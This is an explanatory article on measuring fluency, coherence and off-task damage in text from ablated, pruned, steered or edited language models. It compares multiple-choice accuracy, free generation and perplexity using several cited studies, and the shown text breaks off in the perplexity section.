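# Measuring the quality of text from ablated language models: fluency, coherence and off-task damage

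## Ablation, free generation, and what fluency and coherence mean

Ablation removes the contribution of part of a trained language model, either by setting that part to zero or by replacing it with a value that carries little or no information about the current text. Researchers ablate parts of models to learn what those parts do, to remove a behaviour, or to make a model smaller and cheaper to run. The altered model still produces text, but the text may be unusable even if the ablation achieved its purpose. Usability is hard to measure because text can go wrong in several ways and most scores capture only some of them.

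### From tokens to text

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The network computes a score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the context "So long and thanks for" as an example. In a toy vocabulary of four words, logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

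To generate text from these probabilities, a program picks one token, appends it to the context, runs the model again, and repeats until the model produces an end marker or the output reaches a length limit. The rule for picking the token is called the decoding method. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would come up about one time in three. Sampling can be adjusted with a temperature τ, which divides the logits before the softmax. At τ = 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at τ = 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. Values above 1 flatten the distribution.

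Undamaged models write badly under some of these decoding settings. Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy text is generic and often quite repetitive. Plain sampling can produce weird sentences because, although each odd token is improbable, there are so many of them that they turn up often enough to cause problems. A loop or a stray word is therefore evidence of damage only in comparison with text from the intact model, which is the same model before the intervention, run on the same prompts with the same decoding settings.

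### Layers, heads and the residual stream

The models are mostly transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The running total at each position in the text is called the residual stream. Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) describe it as a shared communication channel running through the model, following Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021).

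Each layer makes two additions. The attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and it consists of several attention heads working side by side. The feed-forward block (also called the MLP) then processes each position by itself. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write the two steps like this, leaving out a rescaling of the input that comes before each block:

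h_mid = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h_mid + FeedForward(h_mid)

The attention term is the sum of one vector per head, and the feed-forward term is the sum of one vector per neuron. In the notation of *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), neuron u contributes a_u c_u, where c_u is a fixed vector and a_u is a number that depends on how the current input lines up with the neuron's input weights. Oskin uses the small GPT-2 design, which has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and 3,072 neurons, and a stream 768 numbers wide. After the last layer, the model compares the total with a vector for each token in the vocabulary to produce the logits.

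Ablation is easy because the stream is a sum, and the other terms still add up when one is dropped. But every later block takes the altered sum as input, so its output may change too. Each block also rescales the stream first, so removing a large term makes the remaining terms relatively larger.

### What researchers remove, and what they put in its place

The smallest removable item is a single weight, one of the numbers that training sets. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, remove a random share of a weight matrix W by multiplying it, entry by entry, with a mask M of zeros and ones:

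W′ = W ⊙ M

Each entry of M is 0 with probability s and 1 otherwise, so s = 0.25 zeroes about a quarter of the matrix. Here s is the intervention strength, a general term for how much an experimenter removes or adds. Roll and colleagues apply the mask to the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) and the three feed-forward matrices (gate, up and down).

The effect of removal depends on which matrix is zeroed. The query and key matrices determine how much weight each position in the text gets, while the value and output matrices determine what the heads carry over from those positions. In a model without bias terms, zeroing the whole query matrix makes all the attention scores equal, so the heads still add an unweighted average over the positions available to them to the residual stream, whereas zeroing the output matrix makes the attention block add nothing.

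Larger units can be ablated in the same way. Ablating a neuron means fixing a_u at 0 whatever the input. Ablating a head means zeroing its output vector, a method that Michel and colleagues introduced in 2019, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). Ablating an entire layer means passing its input through unchanged, so that h_next = h. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) does this to one model, which removes the layer's feed-forward block along with everything else in the layer. In a second model, where each block runs two components in parallel, it zeroes only one of them. This removes less of the block, so counts of ablated layers or components may not be comparable across architectures.

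A direction is a stranger thing to remove, because it has no weights of its own. It is a pattern across all the numbers in the stream, written as a vector v, that tracks some property of the text, such as a hostile tone. One common recipe for finding it, which Izawa and colleagues use for personas, is to average the activations over responses that show the trait, average them again over responses that do not, and subtract. After scaling v to length one, the experimenter removes it from an activation h (the vector in the stream at one position and layer) with

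h′ = h − (h·v)v

The dot product h·v measures how much of h lies along v, and the formula subtracts that component. For example, if h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h·v = 2.6 and h′ = (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08). The dot product of h′ with v is 0.864 − 0.864 = 0, so nothing along v remains. The part of h at right angles to v is unchanged. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) gives the same operation in matrix form and applies it at every layer and every token position. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) explains that a single layer is not enough because later layers can write the component back in.

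Something has to stand where the ablated part used to be, and zero is only the simplest candidate. Li and Subramani object that zero is an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect it to be a component's neutral state. A head whose output hovers around some large constant vector has, in effect, supplied that constant to the later layers throughout training, and taking it away gives them an input unlike any they had before. There are several alternatives:

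- Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of texts, often with a separate average for each token position.
- Resample ablation runs the model on some other input and copies in the value the component has there.
- Optimal ablation, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines it, starts from the mean and adjusts the constant until the model's loss, its average prediction error, is as low as possible.

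*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference texts. They keep whatever is constant, which could include generic processing of grammar. This helps when studying a narrow task, but in work on text quality it means that two papers can both report ablating "the same head" and have removed different amounts of what keeps sentences well formed. Each replacement value also leaves its own artefacts in the output.

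### Steering, editing and pruning

An intervention is any deliberate change to a trained model's weights or activations, and ablation is one kind. Much of the work on text quality comes from studies of other kinds, so it helps to know how closely they resemble ablation.

Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model generates, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. It acts on the same stream as directional ablation, but the amount it adds does not depend on the existing activations, and α has no natural upper limit. Knowledge editing rewrites a few weights to change the model's answer to some question, as when Oskin installs a new association in a single spare neuron. Like weight ablation, it alters the model itself, but it adds specific content, whereas ablation only removes content. Pruning deletes weights, heads or layers to save memory and computation. The arithmetic can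 be identical to that of ablation, but pruning targets the parts that seem to matter least, whereas an ablation study often targets those that seem to matter most.

That last difference is a reason to be careful about applying pruning results to ablation. Findings about how text degrades under mild pruning show the effect of removing parts that were chosen for being dispensable.

### Three separate questions about an altered model

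Evaluating an ablated model involves three questions. The first is whether the intervention produced its target effect, which is the change it was meant to make, such as stopping the model from insulting people or recalling a certain fact. The second is whether the model's other abilities survived. Off-task measures test abilities that the intervention should not affect, such as arithmetic in a model that was changed to stop insults. The third is whether the model's text is still usable to a reader, whatever the topic.

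A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so a single result can mislead. A model that outputs only commas produces no insults, so it gets a perfect score on a target test that checks for them. A model can also lose its ability to do arithmetic and still write pleasant, well-formed paragraphs, so a reader who looks only at the prose won't notice the damage.

### Fluency, coherence, relevance and truth

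"Usable" covers several properties. Text is fluent if it is grammatical and natural, whatever it says. It is coherent if its sentences connect into one consistent train of thought, whether or not its claims are true. It is relevant if it answers or continues the prompt, and true if its claims match the world.

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sea salty?" A good answer would be: "Rain dissolves salts out of rocks, and rivers carry them to the sea. Water leaves the sea by evaporation, but the salts stay behind." Each invented output below fails on one property and passes on the other three.

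| Fails on | Output |
|---|---|
| Fluency | "Rain it dissolve salts out from rock, and river carry to sea. Water evaporate but salts is stay." |
| Coherence | "Rivers bring salt to the sea. Seawater is denser than fresh water. Evaporation leaves salt behind. Some lakes are salty too. Rain dissolves minerals in rock." |
| Relevance | "Whales are mammals. They breathe air, so they have to come up to the surface." |
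| Truth | "The salt comes from the Moon. It falls as dust every night, and the tides stir it into the water." |

The incoherent answer is the hardest to construct. It consists of true, relevant statements with no logical connection between them, because an answer that contradicted itself would also fail on truth. A strict reader might call the statement about lakes irrelevant, and real judges do disagree over such cases.

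Published measures do not always follow these distinctions. Izawa and colleagues have a language model give each text a "coherency score", which they define to include clarity, lack of confusion and the absence of hallucinations (invented facts). Under that definition, the answer about the Moon could lose marks for coherence even though its sentences connect logically. When a study reports a drop in coherence, it is therefore useful to check what its rubric counted.

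In practice, damaged text rarely fails on only one property. Roll and colleagues distinguish repetition loops, drift away from the prompt, jargon-like strings, formulaic output and drift in meaning. Drift away from the prompt is a failure of relevance. A repetition loop could be a failure of fluency or of coherence, depending on what repeats. One word repeated eighty times is not fluent, while a good sentence repeated eight times is fluent each time but incoherent as a whole.

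### Teacher forcing and free generation

A model can be run over a text in two ways, which can give different impressions of the same damage. In teacher forcing, the model works through a text that already exists. At each position, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the program records the probability of the actual next token. The program then adds that actual token to the context, whatever the model would have chosen. Jurafsky and Martin introduce the term for training, where this is the normal procedure, but scoring a model on a fixed passage works the same way. Perplexity on human text, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a passage, is computed this way.

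In free generation, there is no reference passage to supply the context. Each token the model chooses is added to the context, and every later token depends on it. Suppose the reference text is "So long and thanks for all the fish", and an ablated model now prefers "the" after "for". Under teacher forcing, this lowers the probability of "all" at that position, but the next prediction still starts from the correct words "So long and thanks for all". In free generation, the model has to continue from "So long and thanks for the", and if its next choice is also slightly off, that goes into the context too. The ablation also affects the prediction of every new token. A teacher-forced score can register that damage at each position, but it doesn't capture the effect of the model continuing from its own mistakes.

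Fluency, coherence and relevance, as defined above, are properties of text that a model generates freely. They don't apply to teacher forcing, which generates no text.

### Collapse

A model has collapsed when it no longer produces usable text across a broad range of ordinary prompts. If an experimenter ablates a model's knowledge of chemistry and it then writes nonsense about chemistry but writes normally about cooking, it has not collapsed, and the ablation may have worked as intended. A single bad output is not collapse either, since intact models also produce bad outputs. The failure can take different forms on different prompts. A model that loops on one prompt, drifts off topic on the next and prints strings of punctuation on a third has collapsed.

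The similar phrase "model collapse" usually refers to the decline that occurs when developers train a model on text that earlier models generated, and then perhaps train another on its output. This decline can build up over successive rounds as rarer material drops out of the training data. Collapse after ablation, by contrast, involves no training and can appear from the first token that the altered model generates. It is often reversible because many experimenters ablate through hooks, short pieces of code that change activations while the model runs. Hooks leave the stored weights alone, so removing them restores the intact model.

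## How accuracy can hold while generated text breaks down

A damaged model can do as well as the intact one on a multiple-choice test and still fail to write a usable answer. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed eight attention layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct without retraining it. Its average score on five multiple-choice benchmarks went from 69.3% to 69.8%, but its average on five benchmarks that required written answers (mathematics, code and question answering) fell from 22.3% to 13.2%. When they removed eight feed-forward layers instead, the multiple-choice average fell to 64.3% and the written-answer average to 0.8%.

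Guessing explains a little of this gap. Three of the five multiple-choice tests offer two options and the other two offer four, so random picking would average about 40%, whereas random text almost never solves a maths problem. The intact model scored 29 points above guessing. Removing the feed-forward layers lowered that margin by 5 points, or about 17%, but lowered the written score by 96%.

Samples from a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, suggest what text with such scores looks like. Given a school problem about a girl selling clips to her friends, the model still solved it with four attention layers or four feed-forward layers removed. With eight attention layers removed, it began "Let's denote the number of clips" and then produced long strings of digits. With eight feed-forward layers removed, it kept repeating "your and your and your".

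### Beating three distractors or the whole vocabulary

Most multiple-choice tests don't require the model to write anything. A scoring program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the supplied answers, using either each option's letter or its full text, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. The right answer only has to be more probable than the wrong options, whereas in greedy generation the right token has to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary, which in Qwen3-8B, for example, contains 151,936 tokens.

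Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the options are Canberra, Perth, Hobart and Darwin. The probabilities below are invented, and each city counts as one token. The remaining probability is spread thinly across the rest of the vocabulary.

| Next token | Intact model | Ablated model | Among the options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.55 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Sydney | 0.15 | 0.24 | No |
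| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.20 | No |
| Perth | 0.02 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Hobart | 0.01 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Darwin | 0.01 | 0.02 | Yes |

The ablation moves Canberra from first place to third and cuts its probability by two thirds. The multiple-choice result doesn't change, because Canberra is still six times as probable as Perth. But in greedy generation, the ablated model answers "Sydney" every time.

If Sydney had been one of the options, the test would have caught the damage. A multiple-choice test detects a fall in the correct answer's rank only if the tokens that overtook it are also options. In a badly damaged model, those tokens may be digits or the word "your", which no test writer would include.

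When the options are letters, the test can compare tokens that are even further from what the model would write. He and colleagues found that on multiple-choice prompts, the option tokens were usually not among the model's top predictions. They were in the tail of the distribution, where pruning changed probabilities much less than at the top, and the most probable option often stayed the most probable.

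He and colleagues attribute the large shifts at the top of the distribution to the softmax. They removed single layers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared the activations, logits and probabilities before and after, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For most layers, the activations and logits stayed very similar, but the similarity of the probabilities fluctuated widely.

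Damage can change a model's token probabilities a lot while barely changing the cosine similarity of its logits to the originals. For example, with only two tokens, logits of 20 and 19 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If the damage changes the logits to 19 and 20, the old and new logit vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.999. But the probabilities swap, and their cosine similarity is only 0.65. The softmax depends on the differences between logits, so a one-point difference has the same effect however large the logits are.

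For small changes, He and colleagues derive the approximation

1 − cos(p, p′) ≈ Var(Δz) / 2τ²

Here p and p′ are the probabilities before and after pruning, Δz is the change in each token's logit, and τ is the temperature. The variance gives most weight to tokens that were already probable. Adding the same amount to every logit has zero variance and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but raising the logits of some of the most probable tokens while lowering others can change them a lot. The intact model supplied the context at every step of these measurements, so they show how pruning affects a single prediction before any mistake has entered the text.

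### How small errors add up over a long answer

A multiple-choice answer can be scored on a single token, but a written answer can be spoiled by an error at any of its tokens. Suppose an ablated model has a 1% chance of making such an error at each token. On a test that scores one token per question, 99% of its answers would avoid such an error. If the chances are independent, the probability that a written answer of n tokens avoids one is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for 10 tokens, 13% for 200 and less than 1% for 500.

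*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) traces this argument to Yann LeCun and to Dziri and colleagues, and objects that errors are not spread evenly over the tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) estimates that only about 9% of tokens are "key" tokens, whose correctness depends on distant context or general knowledge. The surrounding text largely determines the rest. If the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer, reliability falls more slowly than 0.99ⁿ.

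Uneven risk doesn't by itself make an error-free answer more likely, though. In a 200-token answer, 9% is 18 key tokens. If those 18 carry all of the risk and the expected number of errors stays at two, each has an 11% chance of failing, and only 12% of answers have no errors. That share rises if the total risk is lower or if the errors cluster in the same few answers. The objection also assumes that the model rarely gets routine words wrong. That may be true of an intact model, but the pruned Qwen that repeated "your and your" was failing on such words. The 13% figure is best taken as an illustration of how fast small risks add up, since nobody measured the 1% risk per token on a real ablated model.

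Errors may also make further errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this by planting mistakes in a model's record of its earlier turns on a long task. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the number of planted mistakes rose. Larger models were still susceptible, but Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer were not. The models were intact and the mistakes were whole turns rather than tokens, so the result makes a similar effect plausible after ablation but does not show how strong it would be.

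Exposure bias is the mismatch between teacher-forced training and free generation. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) shows that the total excess error in free generation lies between Tε and T²ε, where T is the number of tokens and ε is the average error per token when the context is what an ideal writer would have produced. The total is at the lower limit when mistakes add up without affecting one another, and moves towards the upper limit when early mistakes spoil much of what follows. Teacher forcing measures something close to ε, because it also supplies a good context. For a 200-token answer the two limits differ by a factor of 200, so free generation could be fine or terrible at the same teacher-forced score.

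He and colleagues followed this process in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with eight attention layers removed. At the first generated token, when both models had the same input, the pruned model's outputs were fairly close to those of the intact model. After that, each model continued from its own text, and the outputs were much further apart. This trace comes from one prompt, the problem about the clips, so it doesn't show how quickly models usually diverge. Divergence isn't always damage, since two good answers in different words would also drift apart on this measure.

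### The same questions in two formats

Comparing averages from different benchmarks can't show whether a model has lost an answer or just fails to write it, because the questions differ too. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, asked the same questions in both formats. They tested Qwen3-8B on 200 questions in each of nine languages from TyDiQA, a multilingual set of questions about short passages. They pruned the model with WANDA, which scores weights by their size and the activations they receive, then zeroes the lowest-scoring ones. They removed half the weights (a sparsity of 0.5) and did not retrain the model.

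Testing in several languages was a way to get different amounts of damage from one pruned model. In open generation, where the model writes its answer without seeing any options, accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English but 21.3 points in Swahili.

Wen and colleagues compared three formats. In open generation, the model read the passage and the question and wrote up to 32 tokens by greedy decoding. In the second format, it also wrote its answer, but the prompt listed the right answer and three distractors. The third format was multiple-choice scoring of the same four answers. To make the formats comparable, they divided each drop in accuracy by how far accuracy could fall in that format. These scaled drops averaged 0.21 for open generation, 0.10 with candidates shown and 0.05 for multiple choice.

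Listing candidate answers improved accuracy in written answers only when the list included the right one, so seeing what an answer looks like did not help by itself. Accuracy was 46.9% without a list, 75.8% with a list that included the right answer, 42.2% with the distractors alone, and 32.1% with four unrelated candidates.

The most direct evidence comes from questions the intact model answered correctly both when writing the answer and when picking it from options. Wen and colleagues counted how many of these became recognition-only, meaning the pruned model still picked the right answer but no longer wrote it. The share was 12% in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. The pruned model got few of the questions wrong in both formats.

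The distractors may have been too easy. Wen and colleagues replaced them with the wrong answers spelled most like the right one, and the overall recognition-only rate barely changed, from 27.2% to 26.5%. This rules out the possibility that the distractors were easy because their spelling was too different from the right answer's. But in the example above, Sydney is a hard distractor because the ablated model prefers it, which is unrelated to its spelling. A stricter test would offer each pruned model its own wrong answer as a distractor.

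#### Where the missing answers went

For the recognition-only questions, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 in the pruned model. For questions that the intact model had already failed, the median rank was 17. Many of the missing answers had dropped because a few other tokens now ranked above them, as happened with Canberra.

A correct answer ranked third should still turn up if the model gets several tries, and it often did. On a subset of 100 questions per language, pruning lowered greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with at least one right answer in ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. This is about what one would expect, since a token with a probability of 0.18, like Canberra, has an 86% chance of appearing at least once in ten independent draws. The ten-sample figure is not much use to someone who doesn't know which answer is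 right, and Wen and colleagues treat it as an upper limit on what the model could achieve.

The recovery looks less impressive when only failures are counted. The pruned model got 560 questions wrong by greedy decoding, and ten samples recovered about 30% of them, compared with about 20% of the intact model's own failures. Pruning therefore produced an unusual number of near misses, but sampling did not recover most of the failures. The recovery rate was 59% for Swahili and only 12% for Bengali and Telugu. Bengali doesn't fit well with the idea that answers merely slip down the ranking, because sampling seldom recovered its failures even though it had the highest recognition-only share of the languages above. The two figures cover different sets of questions, so they don't directly contradict each other, but Wen and colleagues accept that more of the loss may be genuine in such languages.

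Adding one solved example to the prompt also narrowed the gap between the intact and pruned models, from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. The example may have made the answers easier for the model to reach, or only shown it the answer format the scorer required.

Some of the recognition-only answers may be less precise rather than wrong. Wen and colleagues illustrate their argument with the question "When were the Azores discovered?" The intact model wrote "Around 1427", and the pruned one wrote "the 15th century", which they count as wrong even though 1427 is in the 15th century. The scoring program looks for the reference answer inside the output, so it rejects answers that have become vaguer as well as those that have become false. Two other text-matching methods gave results in the same direction, but they would also penalize vague answers.

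#### How far the result extends

The pattern also appeared in other models. The recognition-only rate was 38.7% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 49.6% for Phi-3-mini, compared with 28.1% for Qwen3-8B on the same data. On XQuAD, a second multilingual dataset, the rate for Qwen3-8B was 31.9%. Changing the text that guides the pruning improved results in both formats but barely changed the gap between them.

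Wen and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that the effect of pruning depended on size. In the smaller models, pruning hurt multiple-choice accuracy at least as much as open generation. It clearly hurt generation more only in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues suggest that larger models might store information more redundantly, but they did not test this. Size alone can't explain the difference, because Phi-3-mini is smaller than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and also had a large gap between accuracy and generation.

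These results come from pruning half of all the weights. The difference between the two kinds of test comes from how the tests work, so it would also apply to an ablated model. But the size of the gap could be quite different when an experimenter removes a few heads or one direction. The answers were also very short, so the experiment provides little evidence about fluency or coherence over a paragraph. The prompt included the passage, so the model had to find and produce an answer rather than remember one.

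If a model stops writing a fact after an ablation meant to delete it, but still chooses that fact from a list, the ablation may have made the fact harder to produce without erasing it.

### Steady benchmarks while the text falls apart

Izawa and colleagues found that steering can make a model's text incoherent while barely changing its accuracy on a standard multiple-choice benchmark. They steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards and away from six personas, such as evil, humorous and sycophantic, at increasing strengths. Even at strengths where the coherency score had collapsed, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, which makes the model invent facts.

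In one of their examples, Qwen answered a question about recycling with instructions to be humorous. Without steering, its reply scored 78.3 out of 100 for coherency. The score fell to 45.6 at a steering strength of 1.0, 10.7 at 1.5 and 0.3 at 2.5, where the reply consisted largely of the word "like". Steering towards a persona usually broke the text sooner and more abruptly than steering away from it.

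Izawa and colleagues also ran IFEval, which tests whether a reply follows instructions that a program can check. IFEval scores fell somewhat, but only at strengths higher than those at which coherency was lost. This may be because a rambling reply can still include a required keyword or stay under a word limit. Perplexity was not a reliable warning sign either.

This evidence is only as reliable as the coherency scores, which GPT-4.1-mini assigned. To check them, Izawa and colleagues asked three people to pick the more coherent text in each of 60 pairs. The people agreed with the model 91.7% of the time on average. However, the pairs were easy, as each matched a text that scored above 80 with one that scored between 10 and 30. The check therefore provides little evidence about smaller differences, and the 78.3 for an unsteered joke suggests that style may lower a score by a few points. Neither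 problem is a reason to doubt the score of 0.3 for a page of the repeated word "like".

MMLU scores may have stayed stable partly because Izawa and colleagues added the steering vector only at the response tokens, so it didn't affect how the model processed each question. A multiple-choice answer can also be as short as a token or so, whereas the vector is applied hundreds of times over a long reply. An ablation is typically active while the model processes the prompt as well, so it might lower MMLU scores more than steering did.

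The same researchers also ablated the attention heads that contributed most to the personas, zeroing them at both prompt and response tokens. This sharply weakened the personas, while coherency and MMLU stayed stable. MMLU had also stayed stable when steering badly damaged the text, so the MMLU scores alone could not distinguish the two outcomes.

Choosing an intervention by benchmark accuracy can also mean choosing the one that produces worse text. Steering just three heads gave the best trade-off between persona and coherency in 20 of 24 comparisons, but for the harmful personas, steering the whole residual stream sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less.

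### Good answers in bad text, and bad answers in good text

So far the accuracy scores have come mostly from tests with short answers. Accuracy can also disagree with measures of text quality on longer written tasks, even though a model would seem to need readable text to finish a maths problem. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) found such disagreements in both directions.

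They removed one layer at a time from three models and tested each version on school maths problems (GSM8K), Python programming (HumanEval+) and news summaries (XSUM). They call this pruning, but they removed layers whether or not the layers seemed dispensable, so the single-layer results are more directly relevant to ablation than most pruning research. To assess the generated text, they counted repeated four-token sequences and measured how similar the model's responses were to one another.

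Removing layer 24 from Mistral-7B-Instruct sharply raised both text measures but did not lower the task scores. In the outputs, the model gave a valid response and then kept rambling, which explains why the scores held up. Presumably the scorers detected the answer before the rambling began or ignored the rest, as a user would have to.

The reverse happened in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Removing certain layers sharply reduced performance in maths and programming, but the text remained largely normal. In one example, a pruned model was asked how many eggs 32 chickens lay in a week if each lays six a day. It set out the steps in the right order and in clear English, but calculated 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192. It then multiplied 364 by 7 and got that wrong as well. A repetition count would not detect these errors, and neither would a judge told to ignore correctness.

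Shrestha and colleagues tested whether these failures come from small errors adding up over a long solution. They used 200 arithmetic problems such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and compared the probabilities of the ten digits as the first token of the answer. After they removed layers near the middle of Llama, the right digit became less probable and ranked first less often. The model hadn't written any text, so feedback from its own errors can't be responsible, and removing the layers must have damaged its arithmetic directly. The result also shows that a test with only a few candidate answers can detect damage, provided that it tests the ability that was damaged.

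The same problem occurs in generated code. Without layer 23, Qwen made many more errors in matching parentheses. In one pruned model's program, the only highlighted fault was a square bracket closed with a round one. That error stops the program from running but would barely change a measure of how natural the text looks.

Even after retraining, pruned models lost much more of their score on written tasks than on multiple-choice benchmarks. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers and then trained the pruned models on responses written by the intact ones. One version of Llama kept 90% of its original score on multiple choice but 63% on written tasks. Another, which had lost its final layers, kept 90% on multiple choice, 63% on maths problems and 3% on news summaries. Summarising had held up best of the three tasks when only one layer was missing, so a model's score on one written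 task is not a reliable guide to its scores on others.

Experimenters therefore have to measure both accuracy and text quality, since checking only the answers would have missed Mistral's rambling and checking only the prose would have missed the egg-counting error.

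## Perplexity, loss and KL divergence

Checking answers doesn't measure the quality of the surrounding text, and reading that text takes time. Perplexity is faster because a program can compute it from token probabilities alone, without questions, answer keys or judges. But researchers use the name for two tests. One measures how well the altered model predicts human text, and the other measures how predictable the altered model's own text is. A model can do well on either test and badly on the other.

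### From probabilities to perplexity

Suppose a model reads a text of T tokens and gives the token at position t the probability p(x_t | x_<t), where x_<t stands for all the tokens before it. The loss at that position is −log p. With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the nat. A token that the model was certain of has a loss of 0, a token with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.001 has a loss of 6.9. The average over the text is the cross-entropy loss, and perplexity is its exponential:

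PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_<t))

For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 have losses of 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. The mean is 1.39, so the perplexity is 4. A model that split its probability equally between four tokens at every step would get the same score. The lowest possible perplexity is 1. Each extra nat of loss multiplies perplexity by 2.72, so a badly damaged model can have an extremely high perplexity.

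Perplexity is an average per token, so it is only comparable between models that split text into tokens the same way, as an ablated model and its intact version always do.

The formula doesn't specify who wrote the text or which model predicts it, and the two kinds of perplexity differ in exactly those respects.

| | Fixed-text perplexity | Generated-text perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A fixed sample of human writing | The altered model's output |
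| Model that predicts it | The altered model | Another model, often the intact one |
| Detects | A weaker ability to predict ordinary language | Output that the scoring model finds improbable |
| Misses | Mistakes that build up when the model continues its own text | Repetition loops, bland text and fluent falsehoods |

### Fixed-text perplexity as an alarm

Fixed-text perplexity can catch a collapse that other checks miss. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) showed this for knowledge editing with ROME, a method that installs a new fact by changing one weight matrix in a feed-forward block. After a single edit to teach GPT-J that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, the model produced meaningless text.

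Running a set of benchmarks after every edit would have taken too long, so Yang and colleagues measured perplexity on short English sentences from books, Wikipedia and web pages. By "collapse" they mean a severe fall in performance across benchmarks, which is not quite the same as losing the ability to produce usable text. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity exceeded 1,000. On a standard set of false facts, single ROME edits took GPT-2-XL past this threshold 77 times, GPT-J 85 times and Llama2-7b 21 times.

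Two edited versions of GPT-2-XL show the contrast. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, so guessing gives 0.5.

| GPT-2-XL | Perplexity | PIQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 68.39 | 0.708 |
| After moving Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto | 68.38 | 0.708 |
| After changing the maker of the product Motion from Apple to Microsoft | 6,274.74 | 0.546 |

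Model-editing researchers normally check for side effects with a locality score, which measures whether the edited model still gives the same answers to unrelated questions. In this case, the collapsed model scored 1, the best possible, and the healthy one scored 0. Yang and colleagues attribute this misleading result to the small number of questions and to the task being too easy, since the model only has to complete a few tokens.

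In a wider test of the relationship, various editing methods produced 23 versions of each of three models, with perplexities from normal to about 50,000. Higher perplexity generally went with lower benchmark scores. The worst single edit gave GPT-2-XL a perplexity of 179,838. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,257, so the edited model must have given at least some of the correct tokens less probability than an even spread would.

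The threshold of 1,000 misses less severe damage. After 107 ordinary edits with MEMIT, a method that spreads its changes over several layers, Llama2-7b's perplexity had risen from 37.25 to 99.8, still only a tenth of the threshold. Its score on PIQA fell only from 0.785 to 0.707, but its score on Natural Questions, where the model has to write the answer, fell from 18.6% to 1.2%. Yang and colleagues say they intend the measure for drastic changes, not fine comparisons.

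A fixed perplexity threshold also corresponds to different amounts of damage in different models. Llama2-7b's loss must rise by 3.3 nats per token to reach a perplexity of 1,000, while GPT-2-XL's must rise by only 2.7 because its perplexity is higher to begin with. The increase in loss over the intact model, measured on the same text, is easier to interpret.

Perplexity is calculated the same way for an ablated model, but the increases may differ in size. The Llama2-7b edit that collapsed the model changed the weights far more than a harmless edit did, and an ablation that removes a few heads could cause milder damage that never raises perplexity into the thousands. The sample text also matters, because the English sentences that Yang and colleagues used would miss damage that falls mostly on other languages, as the damage to Wen and colleagues' pruned model did.

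Later researchers kept likelihood as a check on side effects but stopped treating it as sufficient. In 2025, for example, *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* still reported cross-entropy to compare the model before and after the intervention. Izawa and colleagues, however, found that perplexity did not reliably show when steering made text incoherent.

### A good average with a wrong answer in it

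Perplexity averages over tokens, so a long text can have an excellent score even if the model gets the one token that matters wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a strong version of this for a task in which the model reads a string of bits, such as 01010, and has to copy it. The model decodes greedily, and the score is the loss on the correct string, with the model's own output as context.

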